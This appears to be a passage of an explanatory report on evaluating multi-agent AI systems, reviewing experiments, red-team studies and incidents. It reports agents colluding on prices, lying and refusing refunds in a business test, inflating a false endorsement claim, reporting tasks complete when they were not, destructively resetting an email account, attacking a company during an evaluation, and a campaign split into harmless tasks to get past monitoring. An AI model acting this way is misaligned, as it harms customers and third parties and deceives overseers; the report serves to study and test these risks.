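Agents can also get in each other's way because they are too alike. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building trials, 18 of 30 agents created a branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random had a 35% chance of both having chosen it. The name is sensible for one agent, so a unit test would not reject it.

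Anthropic saw the same pattern in less constrained tasks. When each agent in a group had to create something impressive, more than half built a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

Similar choices do more harm when agents share a limited resource. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. To get their jobs through, they set up programs that checked the system 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

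At 30 requests a second, one program makes 108,000 requests an hour, so 22 programs could make almost 2.4 million. The tactic might do little harm if only one agent used it. Many of the requests were presumably retries, so the figures don't mean that almost 2.4 million jobs went undone. The figures also come from a single run, which may have been extreme.

These cases differ from common-cause failures because no agent has to make a mistake. Each agent's choice may be reasonable, and the harm comes from the others making the same choice.

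A tester could check for this risk with a single agent. If the agent is given the same prompt in 30 separate runs and picks the same branch name in 18 of them, a team of its copies will probably collide. The test would have to measure how much the answers vary, since each answer would pass on its own.

Anthropic expects agents to vary more outside the laboratory, where they will have different contexts and often different models. It suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on conventions, but adds that this depends on their instructions and on the model's tendency to collaborate.

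### Simulated markets and committees

Anthropic also tested three to eight agents as competing sellers with the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so each seller gains by undercutting the others until prices fall to about the wholesale cost. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

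Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this and 14 other risks in separate simulations. They include:

| Situation | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Sellers repeatedly set prices | Prices stay high without an explicit agreement |
| Agents compete for cheap computing time | Two agents favour each other and delay the rest |
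| A group discusses a decision under a moderator | The majority prevails over members with more expertise |
| One agent has a higher status than the others | The others adopt its position over a plan that meets the required standards |
| Agents have fixed roles and unclear instructions | They carry on without asking for clarification |

These simulations are more controlled than most open-ended studies. Each has a fixed environment and a preset measure of whether the problem occurred. The researchers repeated every condition and kept the agents' roles, prompts and objectives the same. They changed only features of the interaction, such as who could talk to whom or how much an agent had to pay for guaranteed priority.

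Huang and colleagues report that collusion-like behaviour and conformity appeared with "non-trivial frequency" and under a wide range of conditions. In the group discussions, the majority could prevail even when the moderator initially disagreed. The problems therefore don't depend on one unusual set-up, but these results can't show how common they are in deployed systems, because the researchers designed each scenario so that a particular problem could occur.

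One result is that agents did well when a developer divided up the work either very clearly or very vaguely. They followed the clear assignments, and worked out the roles for themselves when the assignments were vague. They did worst in between, because their attempts to adapt clashed with the parts of the assignment that were fixed. A test suite that uses only carefully written instructions would not reveal this problem.

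Instructing agents to avoid collusion or behave fairly was often not enough. They could continue to exploit the situation if they benefited and nothing in the environment prevented it. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend changing the environment, for example through audits or rules that make collusion unprofitable. They conclude that existing safeguards on single agents can't on their own prevent these risks.

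Their results with warnings support a narrower conclusion, because a developer can also change the model's training. Anderson's post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, gives an example from Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When it left out that training for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Changing the individual model was therefore enough to fix the problem in this case, although earlier training had also caused it.

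Whether price-fixing counts as a failure also depends on whose interests the tester considers, because the sellers' owners make more money when customers pay more. If the tester grades only the sellers' profits, the run is a success, so the tester has to decide beforehand which result the whole system should achieve.

### A village of agents

The AI Village is a much longer and looser experiment. AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI can do, gave a group of agents their own computers, memory files, email and a group chat. The experiment began with four agents running for two hours a day and grew over about a year to 27 agents running for eight hours a day. The agents pursue each goal, such as raising money for charity or opening online shops, for one to three weeks. Kozobarich describes the experiment as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent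 Systems)*.

After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the summary. The summary can keep a conclusion but leave out the doubts that came with it.

In a project to reduce global poverty, the agents built a web page that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents treated the reply as evidence that their tool was useful and stored this claim in memory for use in later messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

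A short test could not have shown the claim growing over a campaign, but it could have shown how the problem started. A tester could give one agent the rejection and check whether the agent reads it as an endorsement. The failure looks more like an individual error that spread through messages and memory than an emergent failure in the strict sense.

In another incident, a group of agents lost confidence in a fact it could check. In a game where some agents secretly had to sabotage shared code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed that it was a saboteur and then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped logs, but some agents still couldn't find the message, and the agent that had first noticed it apologised for spreading unverified information. The evidence was available to everyone, unlike in the hidden-profile tests, where groups failed when decisive facts stayed with one member.

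Corrections from people did not always help either. The agents once spent a day looking for a document that did not exist. When people told them it did not exist, they interpreted the correction as gaslighting. They took the logs of their own search as evidence that the document was real.

Kozobarich argues that many of these failures arise from the group and that more capable models won't automatically fix them. The Village can't settle this, because nobody gave the same goals to one agent working alone. In one session, the agents praised each other's suggestions and, in five minutes, turned an idea for a scavenger hunt into a worldwide project with buried time capsules and a data dashboard. One agent asked to brainstorm alone might have produced an equally impractical plan, and this would be easy to test.

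The Village's membership, working hours and goals also changed over time, and Kozobarich chose which incidents to describe. The article compares the Village to a field site, not a controlled experiment. Its incidents are good sources of hypotheses to test. For example, with a saved copy of the agents' state, a tester could repeatedly restart the poverty project just after the rejection arrived, store the rejection's exact words in memory instead of the agents' summary, and count how often the false claim still developed.

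### Two weeks of trying to break six agents

In a more adversarial study in February 2026, Shapira and colleagues gave six agents access to email, the chat service Discord and their own virtual machines. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches and describe eleven cases in detail. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the system's state showed that it had not.

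In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent told it a secret and later asked it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email. After repeated requests, it reset its email account on its own machine and lost access to its mail. It reported success without properly checking that the secret was gone. This failure involved only one agent and one persistent person, so a good single-agent test could have found it.

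Kozobarich discusses another case, in which two agents correctly rejected an attempt to deceive them. Both had relied on the same sign of identity, which could have been compromised, and they then treated their agreement as extra confirmation. They would have passed a test of the outcome, although the second agent's check added almost nothing to the first.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such vulnerabilities exist, which takes only one clear example. They did not try to estimate how often agents fail. The twenty researchers were looking for weaknesses, so the number of breaches is weak evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary use. The agents also had unusually broad permissions. They ran on OpenClaw, software that is not meant to serve several users at once, and the set-up did not follow its security recommendations.

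People also started most of the agents' actions. The software let agents schedule their own work, but they rarely did so and usually asked for detailed instructions. The study is therefore better evidence about agents that many people can contact than about agents left to interact with each other for long periods.

### Incidents outside planned experiments

Anderson reviews three incidents in which agents acted together. In one, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the company Hugging Face. They communicated through an improvised message board, used methods that other agents had posted there, and in some cases justified continuing on the grounds that their peers were doing the same.

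The group appears to have drawn its members into bad behaviour, but Anderson points out that the agents that read the message board may have been more willing to join in from the start. They were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. To measure the board's influence, investigators would need to compare agents at the same point in the task with and without access to it. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these evaluations and used models that were less likely to refuse such work, so the incident is a poor guide to normal deployments.

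Another incident resembles the proof that safe agents can form an unsafe team. A hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect the campaign from the individual tasks.

Incidents like these show what can happen in real systems, but we can't calculate a failure rate from them because nobody knows how many comparable runs ended without trouble. Public collections of incidents also miss many failures. In their 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues note that these collections include harms only once they become public, and that companies have a reputational reason not to report the rest.

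### What developers test

When AI companies release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests. Anderson found in August 2026 that these cards contained almost no evaluations of several agents together. The exceptions were Vending Bench Arena and some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5. In that card, Anthropic lists "multi-agent orchestration" among the capabilities it tested, but this concerns how well a model can work with other agents on a task, not whether a group of agents behaves safely.

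Anderson's review does not cover later system cards, such as the one for Claude Mythos 5.1, in which Anthropic reports single-turn and multi-turn tests of how the model responds to harmful requests. A multi-turn test normally has one model talk to a user, so even a good result would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in a conversation between agents. System cards also omit some of what developers study. Anthropic published its trials of sabotage and price-fixing separately, 13 days before Anderson's post.

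Companies that build products on these models rely heavily on people to check the results. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 other systems in use or in pilot (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025).

| Finding | Share | Number of systems |
|---|---|---|
| People check the outputs | 74% | 31 |
| A language model judges the outputs | 52% | 31 |
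| Fixed rules check the outputs | 42% | 31 |
| The agent takes fewer than 10 steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 |
| The team uses no benchmark set | 75% | 20 |

Every survey question was optional, so the number of answers varies by question. With 31 answers, the margin of error on the 74% is about 16 percentage points. The respondents came largely through the researchers' professional networks and through events about agents.

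The short runs leave less room for branching, which helps explain how companies manage without many formal tests. In 16 of the 20 teams, people had also fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, so most teams avoided much of the branching instead of testing it.

The study covers agents in general and does not report results for multi-agent systems separately. In the survey, 59% of systems used more than one model, but that can mean just a language model and a text-to-speech model. Only about 8% of systems mainly served other software, so few of them would have needed to talk to another company's agent.

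There is even less direct evidence about multi-agent developers. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agent development, includes two studies that interviewed people about building and debugging such systems, with 8 and 12 participants. A study of testing interviewed 10 practitioners, all from one organisation. Interviews this small can show what developers find difficult, but not how common a practice is or whether it works.

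Public code suggests that many developers concentrate on restricting what an agent can do. Dai and colleagues found that 152 of 157 open-source projects gave agents several ways to do similar things, such as changing a file through a command or an extension. Of these projects, 142 had some form of approval or authorisation, but a check on one method may not cover another. The researchers did not record whether the safeguards worked.

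### Testing in stages

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends a sequence of tests in which the consequences of mistakes gradually become more serious. The advice is for an organisation that controls all the agents in a system.

| Stage | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Gives the agents simplified problems that require coordination or trade-offs |
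| Sandbox | Runs them under realistic constraints, isolated from real services |
| Pilot | Uses them for real work on a small scale, with extra safeguards and supervision |
| Monitored deployment | Uses them fully, watches for known failures and keeps ways to discover new ones |

Each stage also tests the conclusions of the one before. If agents that cooperated well in the sandbox start to duplicate work in the pilot, the organisation should find out why before expanding the system. The agents in a simulation should have the same prompts and tools as in deployment, because a small change in either can alter how the group behaves. To check whether the results hold, Reid and colleagues suggest rewording prompts without changing their meaning.

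To allow for the difference between simulation and reality, they propose multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If 2% of simulated runs fail and the factor is 5, the organisation should plan for a failure rate of 10%. The factor is a judgement about how realistic the simulation is. If no simulated runs fail, the method gives an estimate of zero, whatever the factor. After 100 runs without a failure, it would be safer to multiply the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is 3%, by 5 to get 15%.

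A pilot can hide coordination problems because people supervise it closely. Suppose a travel company tries out the two agents from the hotel example, and an employee checks each booking. The employee notices the room for 4 March and changes it to 3 April. Customers are satisfied and the pilot looks successful, but wrong bookings will reach customers once the company stops checking. The company should therefore count each correction as a failure of the agents. The good results of the systems in Pan and colleagues' survey may also depend on people intervening every few steps.

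In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues advise testing the assembled system over many rounds of interaction, starting with few agents and a limited set of actions. The tests should include injected faults, such as a missing agent or a corrupted message.

They also recommend testing the people who supervise the agents. The organisation adds known mistakes to the work awaiting approval and measures how many the reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted mistakes, or 80%, and also find 8 real ones. If the real mistakes are equally easy to notice, there were probably about 10, and the reviewers missed about 2 of them. Because human review is the most common form of evaluation in Pan and colleagues' survey, this check could be useful even to companies with no benchmark.

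The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote both reports with support from the Australian government, but the reports are advice, not regulation. They explain why staged testing should help but don't measure whether organisations that use it have fewer failures. Reid and colleagues acknowledge in 2026 that current methods leave a wide gap between what organisations test and what happens in deployment. Agents and the links between them can change while a system is running, agents adapt to each other, and running a large team repeatedly can be too expensive.

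The advice is hardest to follow when the agents belong to different organisations. If one company owns the research agent and another owns the booking agent, neither can change the other's instructions or put both agents in a sandbox without its partner's cooperation. They would first have to agree on shared test accounts, access to logs and who must fix a fault in how their agents interact.
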